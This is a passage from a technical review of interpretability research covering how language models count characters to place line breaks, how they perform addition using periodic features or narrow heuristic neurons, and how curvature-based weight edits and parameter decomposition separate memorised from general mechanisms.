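A single boundary head gives similar output with 5 characters left and with 17, so one isn't enough. Several heads with different offsets together give a clear estimate of the characters remaining, and most of that estimate lies in two dimensions.

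Near the end of the network, Claude represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues drew such a boundary using average activations and tested it on real text. It identified where a newline should come next with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Some of the errors come from Claude's uncertainty about the next word.

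### Changing the count from outside

To check that Claude uses the curve, the researchers ablated the dimensions that contain it and, for comparison, random dimensions. Ablating the curve's dimensions raised the loss a lot when the next token was a newline and little otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the activation's position within the six dimensions with the average for a different count, and this was enough to change whether Claude predicted a newline. Both tests gave similar results for the two dimensions that represent characters remaining.

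They also used their account to find inputs that should disrupt the count. In records of changes to computer code, where the string "@@" marks positions, some counting heads attend to it instead of to the previous newline. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line length, the heads attended to it there too, and Claude stopped favouring the newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that were seriously disruptive were mostly associated with code or separators, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to be more disruptive.

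### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the count in open models, using web text wrapped at 150 characters. Newline accuracy was 71% to 78% for Gemma 2 models but only 12% to 20% for the GPT-2 family. Size can't explain the gap, since a Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached 64% while the largest GPT-2, which is several times bigger, reached 20%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more, especially how much formatted text it contains.

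In Llama 3.1 8B, three dimensions captured 97% of the variance among the average activations for different counts, and SAE latents again responded to limited ranges of counts. The best layer for reading the count was later than in Claude, usually between the third and the sixth by T-Tech's numbering.

A model can count characters well and still predict newlines poorly. A linear probe read the position slightly better in Pythia's 160-million-parameter model (*R*² = 0.74) than in the 410-million-parameter model (0.72), yet the smaller model predicted only 36% of newlines. It may lack a good way to compare the count with the line width.

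T-Tech's measurements are correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues intervened on Llama's curve in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). Ablating the curve's three main dimensions sharply increased the error in where Llama broke lines, while ablating three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained a small add-on to move the model's activations closer to an ideal helix, without using its predictions as a training signal. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on newline predictions reduced it to 4.6.

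The neater curve alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved positions on the helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Ordinary training also helped more than the helix training did, although it left the curve almost as irregular as before. The helix training must therefore have changed other activations that matter for line breaks. Although the model clearly depends on the curve, it is risky to treat the curve as the whole mechanism.

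### Ten features or one

Claude's ten latents come from one computation. Each head that Gurnee and colleagues describe affects more than one latent, adding to some ranges of counts and subtracting from others. A model that adds up token lengths to find the end of an 80-character line has to pass through counts of 35 to 55 on the way. Claude therefore learned the latent for that range for the same reason it learned the computation as a whole.

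Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to the curve detectors in image networks, which also divide a continuous variable into overlapping ranges. But the two are similar only in how they respond, since each curve detector has its own incoming weights.

Still, the count as a whole is useful for predicting newlines. Someone who treats it as one feature with many values can say that training selected it because it is useful on its own, as the individual-selection account predicts. That account fails only if the ten latents count as ten features. Lines can also end anywhere in the range, so none of the latents is known to be too useless to learn alone. The clustering experiment by Michaud and colleagues is consistent with either one feature or ten, because it grouped predictions by skill. Line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the 400 largest groups in the smallest Pythia model, which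 would make predicting them a single skill.

It is also unknown how the computation developed during training, because Gurnee and colleagues studied only the finished model. The counting heads might have developed together, or one after another as each made the estimate more accurate over some part of the line. In the second case, training would have selected the heads individually, even though it didn't select the latents that way. Copies of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model saved during training could show whether the whole curve forms at once or covers short lines first and then extends to longer ones.

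Experimenters could also remove all text wrapped at 60 to 70 characters from a model's training data but keep wider text. The count would still pass through 65 on every long line, so a boundary head that works by rotation should be able to compare it with a width of 65. A model that had learned a separate rule for each width would have no rule for 65.

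## Addition: one method or many rules of thumb

There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers and get less than 1,000. A model that learned each sum separately would need an entry for every one, but schoolchildren learn one method that works for all of them. Some researchers who studied how language models add found a single method built from sines and cosines, while others found, in the same models, thousands of neurons that each follow a narrow rule.

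The work on sines and cosines began with small networks trained only on modular addition, which wraps around.

### Adding angles

The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 fit around a circle as the days of the week do, with *a* at an angle of 360° × *a*/*p*, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. A network that stores each position as a cosine and a sine can add two angles α and β by multiplying these coordinates:

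cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For *p* = 7, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The formulas give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for their sum. These are the coordinates of 2, which is the right answer because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

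The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of

cos(360° × *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

So far the frequency *k* has been 1. At higher frequencies, each step covers a larger angle, so the numbers are in a different order around the circle. The table shows the scores for *p* = 7:

| Distance from the right answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
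| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives some wrong answer a fairly high score, but the three together cancel out for every wrong answer. Combining frequencies matters more when *p* is large. For *p* = 113, the nearest wrong answer scores only 0.0015 below the right one at frequency 1.

In 2023, Nanda, Chan and others found that small transformers trained on modular addition use this "clock" method (recounted in *Where Do Features Come From?*, Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023). Zhong and colleagues then found that some modified networks use a related "pizza" method, which averages the two positions instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between 5 and 4 is at 231.4°, half the sum of their angles, and doubling this gives the angle of 2. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite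 sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where its angle is hard to read. Another frequency can place the same two numbers closer together, so this method also works better with several frequencies.

### From memorising to generalising

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained on modular arithmetic could memorise the training examples and then, much later, suddenly start getting unseen ones right. Researchers call this grokking.

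Nanda, Chan and others tracked the change with two ablations. In one, they kept only the frequencies that the finished network relies on, and the network began to improve well before its ordinary performance on unseen sums did. In the other, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. Early on, the network could do without them because it had memorised the answers, but the loss grew as it came to depend on them. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped later, as a penalty on large weights removed the remaining memorised answers.

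The finished networks therefore correctly answer sums that were withheld from training, which a table with a separate entry for each sum could not do. But each frequency raises the score of the right answer by itself, so a network could learn its frequencies one at a time, even though it uses all of them for every sum.

### Why the features are waves

A network could add in other ways, so Edelman and colleagues asked why training favours waves. They studied a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, and trained it on every possible sum. Their explanation depends on the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong one. A network can increase every gap just by enlarging its weights, so they fix the total size of the weights at 1 and look for the network with the largest worst-case margin:

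maximum margin = max over weights of the smallest gap on any sum.

Earlier theory shows that training with a small enough penalty on large weights tends towards this solution. Edelman and colleagues proved what it looks like for modular addition. If the network has at least 4(*p* − 1) hidden units, the weights that connect each unit to the two inputs and the output must be

*u*(*a*) = λ cos(θᵤ + 2π*ka*/*p*),

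*v*(*b*) = λ cos(θᵥ + 2π*kb*/*p*),

*w*(*c*) = λ cos(θ_w + 2π*kc*/*p*),

where the three waves have the same frequency *k* and θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w. Every frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2 must also appear in some unit. For *p* = 71, that makes 35 frequencies.

The table for *p* = 7 roughly shows why all the frequencies are needed. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60, or 0.80 per frequency, and all three give 3.5, or 1.17 per frequency. Each frequency contributes more to the lead when the others are present, because together they give every wrong answer the same score.

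No frequency is better than another by itself, at least when *p* is prime. Renaming every number *n* as 2*n*, wrapping around at *p*, keeps all the sums true but turns a wave of frequency 2 into a wave of frequency 1. The curve detectors in image networks match each other for a similar reason, but for addition the theorem predicts the whole set of features from the symmetry of the task.

Edelman and colleagues extended the result to other groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways to reorder a list. Each group has its own counterparts to waves, called irreducible representations. The theory predicts that the network uses all of them and that each neuron uses only one.

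In the experiments, the margin approached the predicted value for *p* = 23 and *p* = 71. With the more common ReLU units, the weights were still periodic but less smooth. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, and the one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and others examined used only some of the possible frequencies. The theorem also can't explain grokking, because it assumes the network is trained on every sum, which leaves no unseen ones.

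### Slow waves and fast waves in GPT-2

Language models also use waves for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it further on addition questions with numbers up to 260, and it then answered 99.7% of new questions correctly.

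Each layer's contribution to the scores of the possible answers can be written as a sum of waves (Fourier components). Slow waves, with long periods, raise the scores of numbers near the right answer. Fast waves raise the scores of numbers that share a property with it, such as being even (period 2) or having the same last digit (period 10). For 15 + 93, slow waves can narrow the answer to around 108, and fast waves then pick out the number that ends in 8.

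To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered out slow or fast waves from the attention layers and from the other layers, called MLP layers. The dividing line was a period of about 10. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Filtered layers | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6.

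Models that had no extra training on addition made similar errors. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J four worked examples and found that 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. The figure was 73% for Phi-2 and 100% for GPT-4, which needed no examples.

The filters act on the scores that each layer contributes, so they don't show how the layer computed those scores. A lookup table for last digits would also produce a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. So the experiment is good evidence that the model combines a rough size with exact information about remainders, but weaker evidence that the model adds angles.

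### A helix for every number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the stronger claim. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They modelled the representation of a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, plus

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

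A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, hence the name "generalised helix". In 36 + 59, the period-10 circle places 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. Their angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, the sum lands at 342°, the position of 95. The model could identify the answer from the period-100 circle alone if it could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. On the period-10 circle they are 36° apart, so the last digit is much easier to get right.

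Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its representation of that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the real activation. The nine strongest principal components raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. Ablating the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as ablating the whole representation.

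They then traced the sum through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token of the question. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the answer, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for each possible next token. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough to get 80% of the questions right. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* preserved about 75% of the performance.

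Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the crucial step, in which the MLP layers combine the helices. They suspect that these layers multiply sines and cosines as the clock method requires, but they know only what enters and leaves them. The answer helix also had less effect in Llama than in the other models, which may mean that Llama also uses other methods. The number helix worked less well than principal components on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so models probably represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

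### Neurons with narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. It concludes that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" located the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With everything else set to its average activation, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it normally gets right. That figure is the right answer's score as a share of the highest score, not the percentage of problems the model still got right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough.

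Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron that matters for 226 − 68, for example, is highly active when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers is even, when the two numbers are equal, or when dividing the answer by a particular number leaves a certain remainder. An automatic procedure compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that fit each rule. For each operation, it matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one rule.

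None of these rules gives the answer by itself. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 candidates, and a rule for even numbers cuts them to 16. A rule for numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 would then narrow them to 158, 168 and 178. The model gives the right answer because more of the active neurons support it than support any other number.

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29% from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. The model often still answered correctly because several other rules supported the right answer. In a second experiment, they removed neurons whose rules fit a particular problem. Removing 25 of these per layer brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much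 less.

Problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems it got right, so a shortage of matching rules does not explain its mistakes. But those neurons gave the right answer less total support on the problems it got wrong. Some neurons also failed to respond to problems that fit their rule. The difference in support was small, so it only partly explains the mistakes.

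Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 training steps, when it first became good at arithmetic, to 143,000. Neurons gradually acquired the rules they would have at the end. Those that already had their final rule accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution to performance at each stage, and removing matching neurons badly hurt performance throughout. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, unlike in grokking, where one method takes over from another, although nothing is known about Pythia before step 23,000.

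The individual-selection account fits this gradual growth quite well, but these rules are much more general than memorised sums. With numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 subtraction problems have an answer between 150 and 180, and one neuron can help with all of them.

### Last digits and rough sizes in Claude

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add numbers by combining a narrow lookup with a more general estimate. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. On the last-digit path, for example, one feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5.

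For 36 + 59, an estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to identify 95, since 85 and 105 are further from 92. If the estimate were off by more than 5, the answer would be wrong by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of error in other models.

There are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so one lookup feature per pair would cover all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, with each feature serving 100 of them. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude uses these features outside arithmetic prompts. In a biography of someone born in 1936 who died at 59, for example, the feature for 6 and 9 could help predict that the year of death ends in 5. A lookup feature can therefore be much more useful overall than it is on written sums alone, which makes it more plausible that training selected each one separately.

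Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a similar division in open models, but with a group of neurons for each digit. They copied the activations of neurons sensitive to the last digits from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578. If these neurons control only the last digit, the model should answer 573. In Llama 3 8B, such exchanges produced exactly the expected answer 51% of the time for the last digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in Llama 3 70B were lower, between 15% and 33.5%.

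These examples involved no carrying. When Baeumel and colleagues copied in last digits that add up to more than 9, the model usually changed the last digit of its answer without adding 1 to the tens. Another part of the model must therefore handle carrying, perhaps the part that estimates size.

### Narrow neurons as parts of a general code

A neuron that reads a helix can look exactly like a narrow rule. Suppose a neuron receives

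cos(360° × (*s* − 65)/100) − 0.58,

where *s* is the sum, and is active only when this is positive. For sums from 0 to 198, it responds to those between 50 and 80 and between 150 and 180. If it also reads the straight part of the helix, which grows with the sum, it can ignore the lower range. Researchers would then classify it as a rule for answers between 150 and 180. Similarly, a neuron that reads the period-10 circle and is active when cos(36° × (*s* − 8)) exceeds 0.9 would respond only to sums ending in 8.

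Baeumel and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of overlap. Neurons that distinguished the digits especially well showed many of the same patterns that Nikankin and colleagues had found. A neuron for even answers belonged to the group for last digits, and one for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the group for hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that narrow rules may be fragments of the circuits for separate digits, though this was a small check based on looking at activation patterns.

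But any rule that depends only on the last digit can also be written as a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. A good fit to waves therefore doesn't rule out a lookup table. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments are more informative because they show the model can use a helix in place of the original number.

The two accounts are easiest to reconcile in the later layers of GPT-J. If those layers read a helix that represents the answer, many narrow neurons can get their patterns from this one representation, which earlier layers have computed. Each neuron may still have been worth learning, because it helps turn the helix into scores. Removing the helix should break addition as a whole, while removing the neurons for one range should mainly affect answers in that range. The published ablations agree with both predictions.

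This doesn't show how the model computes the answer helix. Layers 14 to 18 might multiply sines and cosines, or they might look up pairs of digits using features that happen to write their results onto a helix. The two accounts still differ on this step, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation.

The model's mistakes don't settle the question either. A bag of rules can fail when too few neurons strongly support the right answer, and a clock can fail when the model has to distinguish angles only 3.6° apart in noisy activations.

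### The same waves in different models

Finding waves for numbers in many kinds of model does not show that they all learned to do arithmetic in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors that models assign to the numbers 0 to 999, and found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model tested. It found the same pattern in simple word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The count involves no learned arithmetic, so its waves must come from how people use numbers.

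They also tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for the last digit (the remainder after dividing by 10) on a transformer with 300 million parameters. It scored close to zero on an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger.

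A simple example shows how this can happen. Let *r* be a number's last digit and *m* the number formed by the digits before it, and represent the number by

*e* = *r* + *Bm*.

When *B* = 0.05, every number below 100 that ends in 7 is mapped to a value between 7 and 7.45, so the last digits are easy to separate. When *B* = 1, the numbers 29, 38 and 47 are all mapped to 11, but the period-10 wave is just as strong because the average difference between one last digit and the next is still 1. Fu and colleagues prove that a wave of the right period is necessary for a linear probe to read the remainder better than chance, but not sufficient.

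They then changed the training text to find out what allows a probe to read the remainders. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its frequency in text, the waves were still present, but the probe did no better than chance. When they moved whole sequences of numbers from one passage to another, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. When each training sequence contained only one number, the score was 45. So a transformer can learn something about last digits from the words around a single number, but it learns more when it sees numbers together.

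Training on addition can also produce features from which probes can read remainders, depending on how the model divides numbers into tokens. In one experiment, models added numbers of up to nine digits, with up to three digits in each token, so each output token required addition modulo 1,000. The models developed clear wave-like features, and probes read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In another experiment, every number and answer fitted into one token. The features then varied with the random starting point and the training algorithm, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance.

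This probably explains an earlier result. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token addition, and it developed no fast waves and got 94.4% of the answers right. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch got 54%, but reached 100% when they gave it number vectors from a model trained on ordinary text. The smaller model could add perfectly once it had suitable features, but training on those sums had not produced them.

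Fu and colleagues show that periodic number features don't have to come from learning to add. Their work doesn't establish whether a model adds with a single clock-like method or many rules of thumb, because they mostly tested number vectors before the model combines them.

### The same neurons for sums, stories and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models have separate rules for different ways of writing a problem. They compared ordinary sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models, and ranked the neurons that mattered most for each format. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap shrank as the lists grew to include less important ones. The shared neurons also tended to follow the same kinds of rules in all three formats.

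They then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the failures, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because each format has its own circuit.

That conclusion is plausible, but the transfer test is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Many of these late neurons directly raise the score of particular answers, so copying their activations partly means copying the answer. The overlap between the lists is better evidence, because the researchers found the important neurons separately for each format. It suggests that each rule covers a narrow set of numbers but applies across different kinds of text, much as Llama uses its addition neurons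 for months as well as numbers.

Experimenters could test the step that remains unexplained by training a model on addition with numbers split across several tokens, but leaving out every sum in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The training data would include each of these digits paired with all the others. A model that adds angles should still get 36 + 59 right. One that learned a separate lookup for each pair of digits should get the approximate size of the answer right but have no reliable way to choose the final 5.

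## Removing weights that serve many inputs and weights that serve few

The helix and the narrow neurons that researchers found in GPT-J are patterns in its activations. Training changes only the weights, so they must store whatever GPT-J learned about addition. If one mechanism handles every sum, all sums should depend on the same weights, whereas separate rules could use different weights for different sums. Knowing how many inputs depend on a given part of the weights, and what a model loses without that part, therefore helps distinguish these two possibilities.

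### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Suppose we move a trained model's weights a small distance ε in some direction, changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Near the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the loss rises by about

½*h*ε²,

where *h* is the curvature in that direction. If *h* is large, even a small change does damage. If it is zero, the weights can move a little with almost no effect.

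*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature to separate weights the model uses for many inputs from weights it uses for only a few. Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a model that recites a text exactly tends to fail as soon as the relevant weights change. But the high curvature is in a different direction for each memorised example, so when curvature is averaged over many examples, it is higher in the directions that many inputs share. Suppose 1,000 texts all rely on one direction, with a curvature of 1 each, and a single memorised text relies on another, with a curvature of 100. Averaged over all 1,001 texts, the curvature is about 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second.

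Nobody can calculate the full curvature of a model with billions of weights, so they used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats one weight matrix at a time. Let *a* be the activations that enter the matrix and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. For a weight direction *uv*ᵀ, which turns a signal along *v* in the input into a signal along *u* in the output,

curvature ≈ average of (*v*·*a*)² × average of (*u*·*g*)².

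The first factor is large if many texts activate *v* strongly, and the second is large if the model's predictions are sensitive to *u*. (Multiplying two separate averages ignores any connection between when *v* is active and when *u* matters.)

### Cutting out the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They edited two of the three matrices in each of three late MLP layers. They wrote each matrix as a sum of such directions, kept the highest-curvature ones that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

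To test recitation, the researchers gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The curvature edit reduced its success rate from 99.9% to 3.4% on these passages and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a separate set of historical quotations. With a competing method, trained on examples of the text it should erase, the model still recited 6.0% of the passages and 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit needs no such examples, although the researchers did use some to choose which layers to edit. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 19.0 to 22.8.

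Curvature may not explain the whole effect. The researchers also deleted the weakest singular directions in one layer, which are the directions a matrix amplifies least and can be found without any data. This left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5.

Editing by curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. A network can learn a random label only by memorising it. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Deleting weak singular directions removed just as many memorised labels but left the classifier giving the correct label for only 58.9% of the images. The curvature edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had apparently stored the random labels in weights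 that weren't needed for classifying images in general.

### Facts, sums and logic

Random labels are an extreme case. Most of what a language model does is harder to classify as either memorised or general, so Merullo and colleagues ran the edited OLMo model on a range of standard tests:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
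| Recalling facts (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The model lost much more of its ability to recall an answer than of its ability to find one in an article. The loss was greatest for rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. We would expect this if the model stores facts separately, since the weights for any one rare fact are useful for few texts.

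The damage to arithmetic was surprisingly specific. In one problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original, including the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Among the mixed reasoning tasks, scores fell most on counting objects (from 62.4% to 39.6%) and multistep arithmetic (from 29.2% to 11.6%).

Average curvature also depends on how common a task is, so this result doesn't establish that OLMo does arithmetic with narrow rules, the kind Nikankin and colleagues argued that other models use. Suppose one general mechanism handles all addition, but only one token in a thousand requires addition. The mechanism's average curvature over all text would then be a thousandth of its curvature on sums, and the edit could delete it along with the memorised passages. Merullo and colleagues accept that rarely used directions might contain precise, sophisticated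 structure. Measuring curvature on sums alone would be more informative, because a general mechanism should produce high curvature in a few directions that every sum depends on, while separate rules should spread the curvature over many.

### Many features on one direction

High average curvature is ambiguous too. Merullo and colleagues interpret it as a sign of shared mechanisms, but a direction could matter to many inputs because many separate features overlap with it in superposition. Suppose that feature *i* is active on a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs, always with strength 1, and that no two features are active together. The first factor in the curvature formula is then

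Σ *p*ᵢ(*v*·*f*ᵢ)²,

where *f*ᵢ is the feature's direction. A single feature that is active on 10% of inputs and points exactly along *v* contributes 0.1. Forty unrelated features, each active on 1% of inputs and each with an inner product of 0.5 or −0.5 with *v*, contribute 40 × 0.01 × 0.25, which is also 0.1.

So the reasoning that survived the edit could rest on a few general computations or on many common features packed into the same directions. To tell which, researchers would have to test whether removing the weights that one feature uses harms the others. The curvature ranking can't show this because it gives each direction a single number for all inputs.

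### Splitting the weights by the inputs that need them

Parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq, Sharkey and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for exactly this kind of separation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the motivation: if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. A more recent version, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

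*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

with more components than the matrix has rows or columns if necessary. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component as reading information along *v* and writing it along *u*.

A separate network estimates which components the model needs at each token, and training reduces the number of components it marks as needed. Training an SAE similarly favors few active latents, but parameter decomposition adds two restrictions. The components must add up to the original weights, and the model's output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the components marked as unneeded is weakened or removed. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

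Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a theoretical toy model that shows how this could separate one mechanism for a whole family from one mechanism per member. It has 64 circuits packed into layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time, and groups of eight circuits that share the same input or output neurons. A simplified group has eight inputs that should all produce the same output *u*. If the network learned eight separate circuits, each input has its own direction, and the matrix is

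*u*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₈)ᵀ.

If it learned one shared circuit, all eight inputs have a direction *v* in common, and the matrix is *uv*ᵀ. Both matrices are simple enough to count as a single component, and each input needs just one component either way. A preference for few active components therefore doesn't separate the eight circuits.

For this reason, the method also penalises components that many inputs need. A component needed *n* times costs roughly *n* log₂(1 + *n*). Suppose that each of the eight inputs occurs 100 times, and that their directions are perpendicular:

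| What the network learned | Cost as one component | Cost as eight components |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate circuits | 800 × log₂ 801 ≈ 7,717 | 8 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 5,327 |
| One shared circuit | 800 × log₂ 801 ≈ 7,717 | 8 × 800 × log₂ 801 ≈ 61,732 |

Splitting the separate circuits scores better, and it passes the removal test because the first input activates only *v*₁, so removing the other seven components doesn't change the output for that input. Splitting the shared circuit into eight equal parts doesn't work, because every input activates all eight parts. Removing any one of them weakens the output by an eighth, so all eight would count as needed on every input. The method should therefore report eight components for the first network and one for the second, although both produce the same output.

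The same example answers the superposition objection in principle, since the decomposition separates eight circuits that look like one heavily used weight direction. But this separation depends on the penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident they have chosen the best one. In some decompositions, they saw signs that single components took part in two unrelated computations.

### Brackets and pronouns

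Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, smaller than GPT-2. They allowed for 38,912 components, and the decomposition used about 10,000. At each token, the model needed about 205 of them.

They then repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many components. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count. They also gave more latents to transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate a layer's computation, and the number in use grew almost in proportion. Parameter decomposition therefore seems to avoid the feature splitting that can turn one latent for "the" into a hundred.

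In one prompt, an opening angle bracket was followed by "u, v", and the model predicted the closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Part of the information reached the last position through general-purpose components that direct attention to recent tokens. The two main ones in the second layer were needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of all tokens. Other components responded mainly to angle brackets. Removing two components that promote the closing angle bracket reduced its probability to 0.046. The model then gave higher probabilities to other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so it still predicted that something needed closing but was much worse at predicting which kind. Closing brackets therefore seems to involve both a shared part and parts for particular kinds of bracket.

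The model handles "his" and "her" less symmetrically. It continued "The princess lost" with "her" and "The prince lost" with "his". Of the 150 components the researchers identified in the first prediction, 95 were also involved at the same position in the second. One group of components carried the information that "princess" is female, but the corresponding components for "prince" were active in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only six components taken from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". It seems to predict "his" by default and "her" only when there is an extra signal. Listing one feature for male words and one for female words would hide this difference.

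These small sets of components are easy to overinterpret. Six components from the princess prompt were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model's 0.586. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to remove the remaining components, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the full set of 150 components protected from removal, it fell only to 0.443.

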